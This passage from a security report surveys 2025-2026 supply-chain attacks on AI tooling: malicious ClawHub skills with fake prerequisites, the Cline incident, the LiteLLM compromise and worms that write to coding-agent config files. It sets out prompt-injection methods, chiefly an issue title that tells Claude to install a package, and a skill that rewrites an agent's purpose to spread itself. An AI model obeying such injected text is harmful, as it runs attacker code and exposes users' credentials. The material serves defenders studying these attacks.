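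Most users add abilities to OpenClaw by installing skills from ClawHub, its public store. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill there required only one file of instructions and an account more than a week old.

### Fake prerequisites

An agent reads a skill's instructions from a file called SKILL.md when a user's request seems to call for that skill. Many malicious skills contained no scripts.

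Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which used nearly the same method (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). The skill offered something useful, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos, but under "Prerequisites" its author claimed that it would not work without a program called openclaw-agent. Windows users were told to download this program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot look inside. Mac users were told to copy a command from a web page and paste it into a terminal. The command was encoded, so users could not easily see that it would download Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer takes saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

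Most of the malicious npm packages of 2025 ran their code during installation, but the attack in these skills began only when a person or an AI agent followed the setup instructions and downloaded the harmful program from another website. When VirusTotal examined one such skill, "Yahoo Finance", none of its antivirus engines flagged the file.

Some skills did contain malicious code. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a calculator skill with almost the same remote-control code as an older malicious package on PyPI. The attacker had changed the address the code connected to. Koi found two skills for Polymarket, a prediction market, that worked as advertised but opened a backdoor whenever the user searched for a market.

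If a person pasted the command from the fake prerequisites, no AI was fooled, and the same text would have worked in any program's manual. If the agent ran the command, the step fails the replacement test. Koi's example tells the reader to paste a script into Terminal, which seems addressed to a person, and VirusTotal also describes users being tricked. Guo and colleagues mention both users and agents. None of the three measured how often an agent ran the command unaided, or how many people lost anything.

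This ambiguity also explains why two studies seem to disagree about how common prompt injection is in malicious skills. The security company Snyk detected it in 91% of the malicious skills it confirmed (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*). Guo and colleagues report that it is nearly absent from the 703 they collected. Snyk counts any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection. Guo and colleagues put most fake prerequisites in a separate category, although elsewhere in their paper they use a fake prerequisite as an example of prompt injection.

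By Guo and colleagues' stricter count, only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) attacked something an ordinary program doesn't have, such as the agent's goals or how it prioritizes instructions. One rewrote the agent's prompt to give it a new purpose, which included spreading the same project to other agents. The researchers regard most of the rest as familiar supply chain abuse in a new format.

### Why the totals differ

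In the first week of February, published counts of malicious skills ranged from 76 to 1,184. Researchers continued counting in the following months, in papers including *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *MalSkills* (2026), which presents a detection tool.

| Who counted | Date | Skills examined | Malicious | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early February | 2,857, all of ClawHub | 341 | A researcher validated every finding |
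| Koi | February 16 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Continued scanning |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 5 | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub | 76 | Confirmed by hand, with many flagged skills still unreviewed |
| Antiy CERT, cited in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | February 5 | Not given | At least 1,184 | Traced to twelve accounts |
| *MalSkills* | March | About 150,000 in seven stores | 400 | A program flagged 620, then people reviewed them |
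| Zhao and colleagues | April 20 | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | A program flagged 2,473, then people reviewed them |

Snyk's count of 76 malicious skills is a minimum, because the team ran out of time to review everything its scanner had flagged. The count of 1,184 from Antiy, a Chinese security company, is harder to reconcile with the others, because it would be nearly 30% of all the skills Snyk had found by then. Antiy may have counted versions of the same skill separately, whereas Snyk counted each skill once.

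Percentages are even less reliable, because ClawHub was growing fast. Koi found that 12% of the store's skills were malicious in its first count and under 8% in its second, although the number of malicious skills had more than doubled. *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that the networking company Cisco counted over 800 malicious skills, or roughly 20% of the store. Those figures imply a store of about 4,000 skills, so Cisco may have divided a later count of malicious skills by an earlier total for ClawHub.

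Duplicates affect the counts most. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues had collected. Only 193 remained after they removed duplicates, and they judged 148 of those to be clearly malicious. They also reviewed 157 skills that another team had confirmed as malicious and agreed that 95 of them were.

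A few attackers can publish a large number of malicious skills. Two accounts published 81% of the 703. In Zhao and colleagues' snapshot, two accounts published 88% of the malicious skills, and one of them, hightower6eu, had 354. VirusTotal publicly named that account at the beginning of February, but its skills were still in a snapshot dated April 20. By July 15, they and nearly all the others were gone from ClawHub.

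### A vulnerable skill is usually not a malicious one

News reports about skills often cite a much larger figure, 26.1%. This is the share of skills with at least one "vulnerability" in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from two other stores, skills.rest and skillsmp.com.

Liu and colleagues used that word for deliberate malware, careless code, and practices that might be dangerous even without harmful intent. Their scanner could not reliably tell the three apart. A skill could qualify if it asked for more access than it needed or didn't specify which version of another package to install. The rate was 67.4% among skills for security testing, partly because such tools have legitimate reasons to do what an attacker would do.

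The researchers thought that 5.2% of the skills had features "strongly suggesting malicious intent". That still seems far too high as an estimate of malware. A later study with several of the same authors examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious (about 0.16%). The samples and methods differed, and stores may already have deleted some of the worst skills, but these effects would have to be very large to explain the gap.

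Snyk's study shows the same distinction. Its scanner found problems it rated critical in 534 of 3,984 skills, while the researchers had confirmed 76 skills as malicious. A vulnerable skill can still help an attacker. For example, if it tells the agent to read posts from a public forum, anyone can post a prompt injection there without changing the skill.

### What scanners miss

OpenClaw responded to the first reports by having VirusTotal check every skill on ClawHub. VirusTotal compares each skill with files already in its database. If that gives no verdict, Google's Gemini model analyzes the skill's instructions and any scripts. ClawHub approves skills that Gemini classifies as harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the check every day in case a skill that looked safe turns out not to be.

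OpenClaw said in its announcement that this was "not a silver bullet", because malicious instructions in ordinary language would not match a virus signature. The tests by Yang, Ying and colleagues support that. They included a set of malicious skills that expressed the harmful behaviour mostly in prose. Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of these using fixed rules alone, and 96.8% when a language model also read them.

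But a scanner that reads prose has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate, and many harmless skills need passwords or install other programs. With the same model, Cisco's scanner blocked 17.8% of harmless skills across the whole study. Some scanners blocked a telephone-call skill for sending its API key to the company that had issued it, which is how logging in normally works. NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub, and few users are likely to heed a warning that appears on nearly half of them. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner never blocked a harmless skill, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

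Attackers also adapted by putting the malicious command on an external website, where a program that read only the skill would not find it. In *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight*, the research group OpenSourceMalware described skills that sent people to a polished imitation of an official OpenClaw download page, and the command was on that page.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found five more malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May. In one, the publisher added 22 MB of meaningless characters after the malicious command, making the file too large for many scanners to process. Two others reused the fake-prerequisite trick with new servers. The remaining two contained no ordinary malware. One posed as a financial adviser and had the agent recommend products through links that earned the skill's publisher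 a commission. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme to drive up the price of a token.

Those two are closer to attacks on AI itself, because the publisher profited from what the agent advised or did. However, a dishonest comparison website could collect the same commissions.

### A bug report that gave orders

The Cline incident is the strongest candidate so far for a real attack that depended on fooling an AI. Cline is an open-source coding agent. On December 21, 2025, its developers set up a bot to sort new GitHub issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. The bot was Anthropic's Claude, running in Cline's build pipeline with permission to execute shell commands.

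The security researcher Adnan Khan, who had also written about the Nx flaw in August, noticed the danger within days. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains how an attacker could get from an issue's title to Cline's publishing credentials:

1. The pipeline put the title directly into Claude's prompt. An attacker could write a title telling Claude to install a certain package before continuing.
2. Installing the package would run a script that Claude had no chance to inspect. Khan tried this on a copy of the project, and Claude obeyed every time.
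3. The bot could not change Cline's code, but it shared a cache of saved files with the pipeline that published a new test version each night. The script could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then put altered ones in their place.
4. The nightly pipeline would load the altered files and run the attacker's code. That pipeline held tokens for publishing Cline to npm and two extension marketplaces.

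The attack on Ultralytics in 2024 had also gone through a build cache, and the last two steps involve no AI.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and got no reply to the report or to several later messages. He published the flaw on February 9, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes. The company then tried to cancel its tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, according to its *Post-mortem* (2026). On February 17, someone used the npm token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

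The only change in the new version was an added instruction that installed OpenClaw. It did not start OpenClaw, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken users' data. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites a blog's estimate of 4,000 downloads. Counting each download as a machine, as the headline does, probably overstates the number of people affected. Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users, were not affected.

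### Which links have evidence

Khan's article shows the attack was possible. Some of the evidence that someone carried it out comes from Michael Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Bargury searched public archives of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from January 28, twelve days before Khan's article. An account called glthub-actions, with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", had used the issue's title to tell Claude to install a "cline-agent-helper". The wording closely resembled Khan's tests, which had been in a public copy of the project. Five minutes after posting the issue, the account closed it and changed the title to "user error".

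| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The bot could be fooled by a title | Khan's tests, and Cline's own account | Confirmed |
| Someone posted such a title on the real project | The issue Bargury recovered | Confirmed |
| Claude ran the command | The timing, and what happened afterwards | Inferred |
| Someone tampered with the cache | Unusual failures in the nightly pipeline from January 31 to February 3 | Likely |
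| The attacker got the npm token this way | An anonymous email to Khan on February 10, claiming to have working Cline credentials | Inferred |
| Someone published version 2.3.0 with a stolen token | Cline's account and the official advisory | Confirmed |

The attacker deleted the script that Claude would have downloaded, and Bargury could not recover it. Bargury still attributes the theft to glthub-actions with high confidence. Khan is more cautious and calls the bot the most obvious way in, but not a certain one. Cline explains what an attacker "could" have done with an issue title but does not confirm that anyone did it, and the AI Incident Database says only that someone "reportedly" exploited the bot.

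The evidence still supports the inference. A title designed to exploit the flaw appeared on the real project, signs of cache tampering followed within days, and this route would have exposed the token that was stolen. Another route would require a second flaw that neither Khan nor Cline has described.

If the inference is right, the first step fails the replacement test, because an ordinary program that sorted bug reports would have ignored a request to install something. Cline is then also a stronger case than Amazon Q or Nx, because the attacker got in through the AI. In the other two attacks, the attackers could already run code on victims' machines before they involved an AI assistant.

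The Cline attack was more like an ordinary attack than it sounds, because in both cases a build pipeline acted on text from a stranger. Bargury found that glthub-actions had attacked a test project belonging to the software company New Relic the day before posting the Cline issue. The attacker hid a command in the name of a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and an ordinary script ran it. The Nx attacker had done much the same with the title of a pull request. Cline's developers made the comparison themselves, writing that a bot with such permissions was equivalent to giving every GitHub user access to a shell.

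New Relic had set up that project for bug hunters, who look for security flaws in return for rewards. This is one reason Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter, and the harmless payload fits that explanation. So the attacker may not have been a criminal, even though this case looks like the best early example of criminals fooling an AI to break into a company.

### Projects that ran commands when opened

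Coding agents also had flaws that let an attacker run commands through a project's settings. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before working in it. In versions before 1.0.111, a bug allowed code in the project to run before the user answered (CVE-2025-59536). The victim only had to start Claude Code in a folder that came from an attacker.

The security company Check Point described this flaw and a related one, CVE-2026-21852, in February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed both. The second flaw let a project's settings send Claude Code's requests, which included the user's API key, to an attacker's server before Claude Code asked whether to trust the project. Check Point did not report any attacks using either flaw, so this report counts them as vulnerabilities rather than incidents.

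Both would pass the replacement test, since any program that obeys a project's settings too early has the same weakness. Other flaws in AI code editors did depend on the model. Liu and colleagues mention 24 disclosed in 2025, known together as IDEsaster, in which prompt injection could make an editor's AI misuse its tools.

An attacker who can already change Claude Code's settings can run code without exploiting a flaw. One of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected, project-init, used a feature that runs a chosen command at the start of each session. Its setup script added a command to download and run the attacker's code, which would run each session even if the user never used the skill again. Worms began writing to the same kind of settings file later in 2026.

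## March 2026: the compromise of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an AI gateway made by BerriAI. AI providers expect requests in different formats, so a developer who uses several providers normally has to write separate code for each. LiteLLM accepts requests in OpenAI's format and translates them for more than 100 models. Developers can use it as a library inside a Python program or run it as a proxy, a server that handles AI requests for a whole team.

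The gateway holds a key for every provider the team uses. It may also hold cloud credentials, because many companies get their models through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud. If the company has been careless with permissions, these credentials may also give access to its files and databases. Ben Read of Wiz told Williams (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, that LiteLLM sits where "the most sensitive material accumulates".

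LiteLLM had 15 to 20 million installs a week, by PyPI's count. On March 24, 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it. The group had started by attacking a security tool unrelated to AI.

### From Trivy to Telnyx

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run it in their build pipelines. Trend Micro points out that a security tool there has the same access as the tools that release the software.

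In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub pipeline and stole a privileged token, according to Aqua Security. Trivy's developers disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced their credentials, but they did not cancel all the old ones at once. They wrote in their advisory, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces, that the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

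On March 19 the attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with the GitHub Action that many projects use to run Trivy in a pipeline. Projects usually choose a version of an action by its tag, a label that anyone with enough access can point at different code. The attacker did this to 76 of the 77 tags, so pipelines that asked for an old, trusted version ran the attacker's code. Projects that specified a clean version by its commit hash, a fingerprint of the code, were safe. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), people could also download malicious copies from Docker Hub, a store of ready-to-run software images, until March 23.

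The malicious Trivy stole credentials from the pipelines that ran it, and TeamPCP used some of these to attack other software projects:

| Victim | Date in March | Credentials the attackers used | What they did with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 19 | A token from Trivy's pipeline, and others that survived the clean-up | Published a malicious scanner and redirected tags |
| Checkmarx | 23 | Credentials stolen through Trivy | Redirected tags on two GitHub Actions and published two malicious editor extensions |
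| LiteLLM | 24 | PyPI publishing credentials and a GitHub token belonging to the chief executive | Published two malicious versions and exposed private code |
| Telnyx | 27 | A PyPI token | Published malicious versions |

Checkmarx also makes tools that look for security flaws in code. McCarthy's *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack* (2026) counts 126 redirected tags there. Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* identifies the two extensions, which the attackers published on Open VSX.

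Like Trivy, Checkmarx had trouble getting the attackers out. Its Docker Hub credentials still worked 30 days after the first clean-up, and in April the attackers used them to publish a malicious image of a Checkmarx scanner. An automatic update tool at the password manager company Bitwarden downloaded the image, and Bitwarden lost an npm publishing token as a result.

Telnyx sells telephone services, and its Python library lets programs use them. PyPI attributes both the LiteLLM and Telnyx releases to a token exposed through Trivy. Telnyx then adopted Trusted Publishing, according to Akamai.

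### How the attackers got LiteLLM's credentials

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer blame the compromise on a malicious version of Trivy and three weaknesses in their own pipeline (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the security scan could read credentials meant for the release step. Those credentials were permanent. The pipeline also installed the newest version of Trivy instead of a fixed one.

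This is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't fully support it. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined the scanning job's logs and found that the job could access more than 230 secrets, including keys for dozens of AI providers. But every sampled run between March 19 and 24 had installed Trivy 0.69.3, a clean version.

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says Trivy's GitHub Action took the token. Boost Security found no use of that action in LiteLLM's project and thinks someone more likely downloaded the malicious program directly from GitHub or as a Docker image, in the pipeline or on a developer's machine. Dholakia and Jaff still described the pipeline explanation only as their current understanding.

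There is better evidence that the same group attacked both projects. TeamPCP claimed responsibility for both attacks, and during each one, many GitHub accounts flooded the public discussion with empty comments such as "Thanks, that helped!" Boost Security found that at least 89 of the 123 accounts used against LiteLLM had also been used against Trivy. Many of the accounts were years old and seemed to belong to real developers, whose logins the group had probably stolen.

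### Malware that ran whenever Python started

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC. They had put their code in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy, so it ran only when a program loaded the proxy.

Thirteen minutes later they uploaded version 1.82.8, which removed that limit. It included a `.pth` file. Each time Python starts, it reads the `.pth` files in the folder that holds installed packages. These files mainly tell Python where else to look for code, but Python also runs some of their lines as commands. Once someone had installed version 1.82.8, starting any program with that copy of Python also started the malware, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

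The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, `.env` files, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked as if it belonged to LiteLLM. McCarty and Aguirre's *PyPI package with 3.6m daily downloads is compromised* reports more than 50 sources of credentials. The malware also tried to install a backdoor. If it was running on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that a company manages together, it tried to read all the cluster's secrets and spread to every machine.

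Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the credential stealer in this campaign SANDCLOCK. In describing it, Google emphasises AWS keys and GitHub tokens, which TeamPCP took from its victims' build environments.

The malware was discovered because a mistake in its code crashed an engineer's machine at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents. An MCP plugin in Cursor had installed LiteLLM on the machine as a dependency. The malware started a second Python process, but that process read the same `.pth` file and started another, and so on until the machine ran out of resources. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) says the engineer used Claude Code to help find the cause. The company then alerted PyPI and LiteLLM's developers.

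Someone posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48 UTC. An hour later the attackers, who by then controlled the LiteLLM chief executive's account, closed the warning without comment. Over the next twelve minutes they made 70 of the company's private repositories public and replaced the front pages of 182 of the executive's personal projects with the line "teampcp owns BerriAI". Some of the exposed repositories appeared to contain settings for customers' live systems.

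### Forty minutes or three hours

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available, even among the organisations that dealt with them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. An alert from NHS Digital, part of England's health service, gives start and end times almost three hours apart.

PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI quarantined the packages itself and the figure fits the other known times. PyPI says the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and it quarantined the packages 1 hour and 12 minutes later. If the packages had been up for only 40 minutes, PyPI would have removed them before anyone reported them. LiteLLM's advice was more cautious than its estimate, telling anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check for the malware.

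The download counts differ too, mostly because they cover periods of different lengths. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996, which assumes that the packages were up for 46 minutes. The rates are similar, at roughly 800 downloads a minute for PyPI's count and 1,000 for Hnyk's.

Many people got the malicious versions because their software was set to accept any new release. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. These packages spread the malware only if someone installed them during the few hours the malicious versions were available. FutureSearch's engineer got LiteLLM indirectly, through a package that depended on it.

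### Downloads are not victims

There were fewer victims than downloads, for several reasons. A build pipeline may install the same package hundreds of times a day, so one company can account for many downloads. Security researchers and mirror sites download packages without running them, as they did with the fake DeepSeek packages in 2025. The malware in version 1.82.7 ran only if the proxy ran. Some of the machines that ran the malware would have been temporary and held no valuable credentials.

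Download counts can also understate the harm, because a company might download a package once and install the copy on many machines, and a single machine might hold the credentials for an entire business. But many companies that used LiteLLM as a gateway were unaffected, because the proxy's official Docker image used fixed versions of its dependencies and did not include the malicious packages.

The largest estimate of victims came in August, when the security company CloudSEK described 153 GB of stolen credentials. CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* reports that the leak potentially compromised over 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. CybelAngel's *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 2,000.

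These figures probably don't describe LiteLLM alone. There were over three times as many pipelines as downloads, which would be strange if each pipeline had fetched its own copy. CloudSEK may have counted individual runs of the same pipeline, or the data may include thefts from other parts of the campaign, such as the Trivy compromise. Some organisations whose credentials appear in the data may also have cancelled them before anyone could use them to break in.

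Wiz told Williams that the thieves checked whether stolen secrets worked, then used them to explore victims' AWS accounts and interfere with their GitHub pipelines, in some cases within 24 hours. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, worked on numerous cases connected with the campaign, but Google does not say how many involved LiteLLM.

### How TeamPCP made money

TeamPCP has used several other names, including PCPcat and ShellForce, according to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police later charged two men they allege are members.

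Google says TeamPCP made money from the credentials it stole by partnering with ransomware gangs and with groups that steal data and demand payment not to publish it. Google does not name the partners or give any sums, so TeamPCP's income up to March is unknown. It is also unclear whether the partners paid for the credentials in advance or shared the ransoms afterwards.

Boost Security's observations fit this arrangement. The company thought TeamPCP had more opportunities than time to exploit them, which would be a good reason to pass some on. It also saw members of the wider community around LAPSUS$, a group known for data theft and extortion, coordinating in TeamPCP's Telegram channel. Checkmarx (2026) found that attackers had used credentials from the March attacks to copy data from its GitHub repositories on March 30. Criminals published the data on April 25 in what McCarthy calls a LAPSUS$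 data dump.

TeamPCP seems to have wanted attention as well as money. It defaced projects belonging to LiteLLM's chief executive the same day, which a thief who wanted to keep using LiteLLM's publishing credentials would not have done. It had taunted Trivy's developers in much the same way. Later in the year it turned to worms that spread between projects by themselves.

### Did TeamPCP want AI keys?

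TeamPCP may have chosen LiteLLM for the AI keys it holds. Few other programs collect keys for so many AI providers, and the attackers put their first malicious code in LiteLLM's proxy, the part most likely to hold them. They could choose among many targets because many projects used Trivy, and they attacked LiteLLM only five days after tampering with Trivy, which suggests that LiteLLM was a high priority. Google wrote in May that attackers like TeamPCP had "begun targeting AI environments", and warned that the LiteLLM compromise could expose many AI keys.

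However, the attackers' next step suggests that they weren't particularly interested in the proxy. Within 13 minutes they had changed the malware to run on any computer with LiteLLM installed, which let them reach many more machines, but the additional ones weren't running the proxy. The malware collected the usual credentials, which included AI keys because developers keep them in environment variables and `.env` files. The torchtriton attacker could have found such keys there in 2022. Snyk says the malicious version of Trivy, which isn't AI software, carried the same credential-stealing code.

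The group's own messages also suggest that popularity mattered in its choice of target. On the morning of March 24, Adnan Khan, who had reported the Cline flaw, saw two posts in TeamPCP's Telegram channel. Neither mentioned AI. One promised "another large Supply chain attack", and the other hinted at the target by mentioning a GitHub project with over 35,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

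The group's other victims are hard to explain if it was looking for AI keys. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign through Trivy, npm, Aqua Security's internal GitHub account and Checkmarx before it reached LiteLLM and Telnyx. Of these, only LiteLLM is AI software. Three days after compromising LiteLLM, a rich source of AI keys, the group attacked Telnyx, a library for making phone calls.

TeamPCP published only to PyPI, although Dholakia and Jaff say that LiteLLM's pipeline also held the credentials for publishing Docker images. A thief who wanted keys from working gateways would have had good reason to tamper with the proxy's official Docker image. That TeamPCP didn't is weak evidence that it wasn't specifically after those keys, because the group may never have obtained the Docker credentials, or may have run out of time when the malware started crashing machines.

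Most of the experts Williams interviewed thought the credentials mattered more than the AI. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs said LiteLLM was attractive because it was popular and close to valuable secrets, and Williams concludes that it would have been attractive whether or not the attacker cared about AI. Greg Crowley of eSentire called the incident "a classic supply chain and identity hygiene problem wearing an AI label". The attack also passes the replacement test at every step, because a stolen token and a `.pth` file would have worked the same way with any popular Python package.

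TeamPCP most likely searched the credentials it had stolen through Trivy, found one that could publish a very popular package, and used it. LiteLLM's users had unusually valuable keys, and the group may well have known that, but it treated AI keys as one of many things to steal.

### The October attack on LiteLLM

A second attack on LiteLLM shows more clearly how attackers search for AI keys. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Its staff removed the file containing it but never cancelled the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) recounts that an attacker used the key on October 10 and found a GitHub token in the system, which gave them control of all the company's code.

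On October 21 the attacker made LiteLLM's release process fetch a malicious version of the code. They then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishing after March, but that only guarantees that a release comes from the project's own pipeline, as this one did. The attacker also published malicious Docker images, which TeamPCP had not done. According to Martin, Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package, which was on PyPI for about two hours.

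This attacker was clearly interested in AI. According to Wang, they searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys for running AI models. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the malware took providers' keys directly from the proxy's database, along with logins for AI coding tools. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing which AI models they could use with stolen AWS logins. Wiz recognised the pattern as LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models at someone else's expense.

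LiteLLM and FutureSearch don't mention any step for reading the proxy's database in their descriptions of the March malware, and the activity Wiz saw afterwards was ordinary exploration of cloud accounts and code. Nobody has publicly identified the October attacker, so the two attacks may differ because separate groups carried them out, or because AI access became more valuable over those seven months.

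## April to August 2026: worms that wrote to coding agents' configuration files

The worm Shai-Hulud, malware that spread itself through npm in September 2025, is a good baseline for the attacks of 2026 because it did many of the same things without involving AI. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that it infected more than 500 packages. The worm searched developers' machines for GitHub tokens and cloud keys, then logged in to npm as the developer and published infected versions of that developer's packages.

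A second version appeared on November 24 and infected 796 packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) explains how it spread:

1. Someone installed an infected package, and npm ran its install script, which started the worm.
2. The worm looked for an npm token in the settings file where npm normally keeps one, and checked that the token worked.
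3. It searched npm for packages belonging to the token's owner and selected up to 100 of them.
4. It downloaded each package, added a copy of itself and an install script, raised the version number slightly, and published the result as an ordinary update.

One stolen token could therefore infect 100 more packages without any further work by the attacker.

This version also gave the attacker continued access to the computer by registering it as a runner, a machine that carries out jobs for a GitHub project. The attacker could then send it commands by posting in a GitHub discussion, though Datadog Security Labs saw no sign that the attacker had done so. If the worm found no working credentials for either GitHub or npm, it tried to delete the user's home folder.

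### Bitwarden and SAP

On April 22, 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line program, which lets developers fetch passwords from a terminal. They did this by compromising a GitHub Action in Bitwarden's build pipeline, and the company connected the incident with the wider attack on Checkmarx. The malicious version was available for about an hour and a half. The package usually has more than 70,000 downloads a week, but a user on Bitwarden's forum said this version had 334. Bitwarden found no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' stored passwords.

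The malware contained the words "Shai-Hulud: The Third Coming", according to BeyondMachines, a security news site. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, attributed the attack to TeamPCP in a notice that also described the malware's worm-like spread. Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* said the company had no intelligence connecting the attack to TeamPCP's attacks in March. A connection is still likely, because the April attack on Checkmarx used credentials that still worked after its clean-up in March, and the Bitwarden malware sent stolen data to the same web address as the Checkmarx malware.

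Besides the usual tokens and SSH keys, the malware stole the configuration files of the AI coding tools Claude, Cursor and Aider, but it did not write to those files. They can contain API keys, so Sophos advised victims to replace any secrets in them.

A week later, attackers used the same kind of file to run malware. On April 29 they published malicious versions of four npm packages from the German business software company SAP. The Hacker News' *SAP-Related npm Packages Compromised* (2026) describes how the malware added itself to every GitHub repository it could change, along with a settings file for Claude Code and another for Visual Studio Code. Opening one of those repositories in either program would start the malware.

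Researchers named this worm Mini Shai-Hulud. It encrypted the stolen data so that only the attacker could read it, unlike in the Nx attack, where anyone who found the public repositories could download the victims' secrets. It also stopped running if the computer's language was set to Russian.

### How TanStack's own pipeline published the worm

The largest early wave began on May 11 with TanStack, a collection of libraries for building web applications. TanStack used npm's version of Trusted Publishing, so there was no permanent npm token to steal. GitHub issues a temporary identity token to the project's release pipeline, and npm accepts it because the project has registered that pipeline as its publisher.

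TanStack's *Postmortem* reconstructs how the attacker got hold of an identity token:

1. On May 10 the attacker made a copy of a TanStack project on GitHub and added a malicious file. The copy had an unrelated name, which hid it from people searching for copies of the project.
2. The next morning the attacker proposed a change to the real project. An automatic check built the proposed version to measure its size, and this ran the malicious file. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer's approval before running checks on a newcomer's code, but TanStack had configured this check in a way that skipped approval.
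3. The check had read-only access to the code, but it could still save files to a cache that it shared with the release pipeline. The malicious program put altered files there, under the name that the release pipeline would look for. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it.
4. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted two unrelated changes from other people. Each change started the release pipeline, which loaded the altered files.
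5. The attacker's code read the identity token from the pipeline's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. TanStack's pipeline never reached its own publishing step, because the malware had made the tests fail.

The malicious Nx packages in 2025 were exposed by their lack of provenance, the signed record of a package's origin. That check would not have flagged TanStack's malicious packages, which had provenance because they came from the project's own pipeline. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that some developers now see Trusted Publishing as both useful and risky, since anyone who takes over the pipeline can publish every package connected to it.

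TanStack shared this weakness with SAP. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* traces three of the four malicious SAP packages to Trusted Publishing, which was exploitable because npm trusted the whole repository.

None of this required AI, and little of it was new. The attackers of Ultralytics and (probably) Cline had already tampered with build caches, and Adnan Khan had documented the technique in 2024. The script for reading the pipeline's memory was an exact copy of one from the tj-actions attack of March 2025, including a comment crediting its source. Anthropic's model was not involved, but the attacker gave the malicious change a fabricated author called "claude", perhaps because developers are used to seeing coding agents' names on changes.

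An outside researcher reported the packages to TanStack within about half an hour. TanStack thought it had been lucky, because an attack that did not break the tests might have gone unnoticed for hours. The maintainers had to wait for npm's staff to remove most of the packages, because npm does not let a project withdraw a package that others depend on.

### AI packages in the May wave

The worm then spread to other developers' packages. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, gives counts of at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions as of May 12. LiteLLM, which was not affected this time, put the total at over 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI. SafeDep, a security company, counted more than 400 versions. The packages divide up roughly as follows:

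| Publisher | Packages | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | 42 | Building web applications |
| UiPath | 65 | Automating office work |
| Mistral AI | 3 on npm, 1 on PyPI | Using Mistral's AI models |
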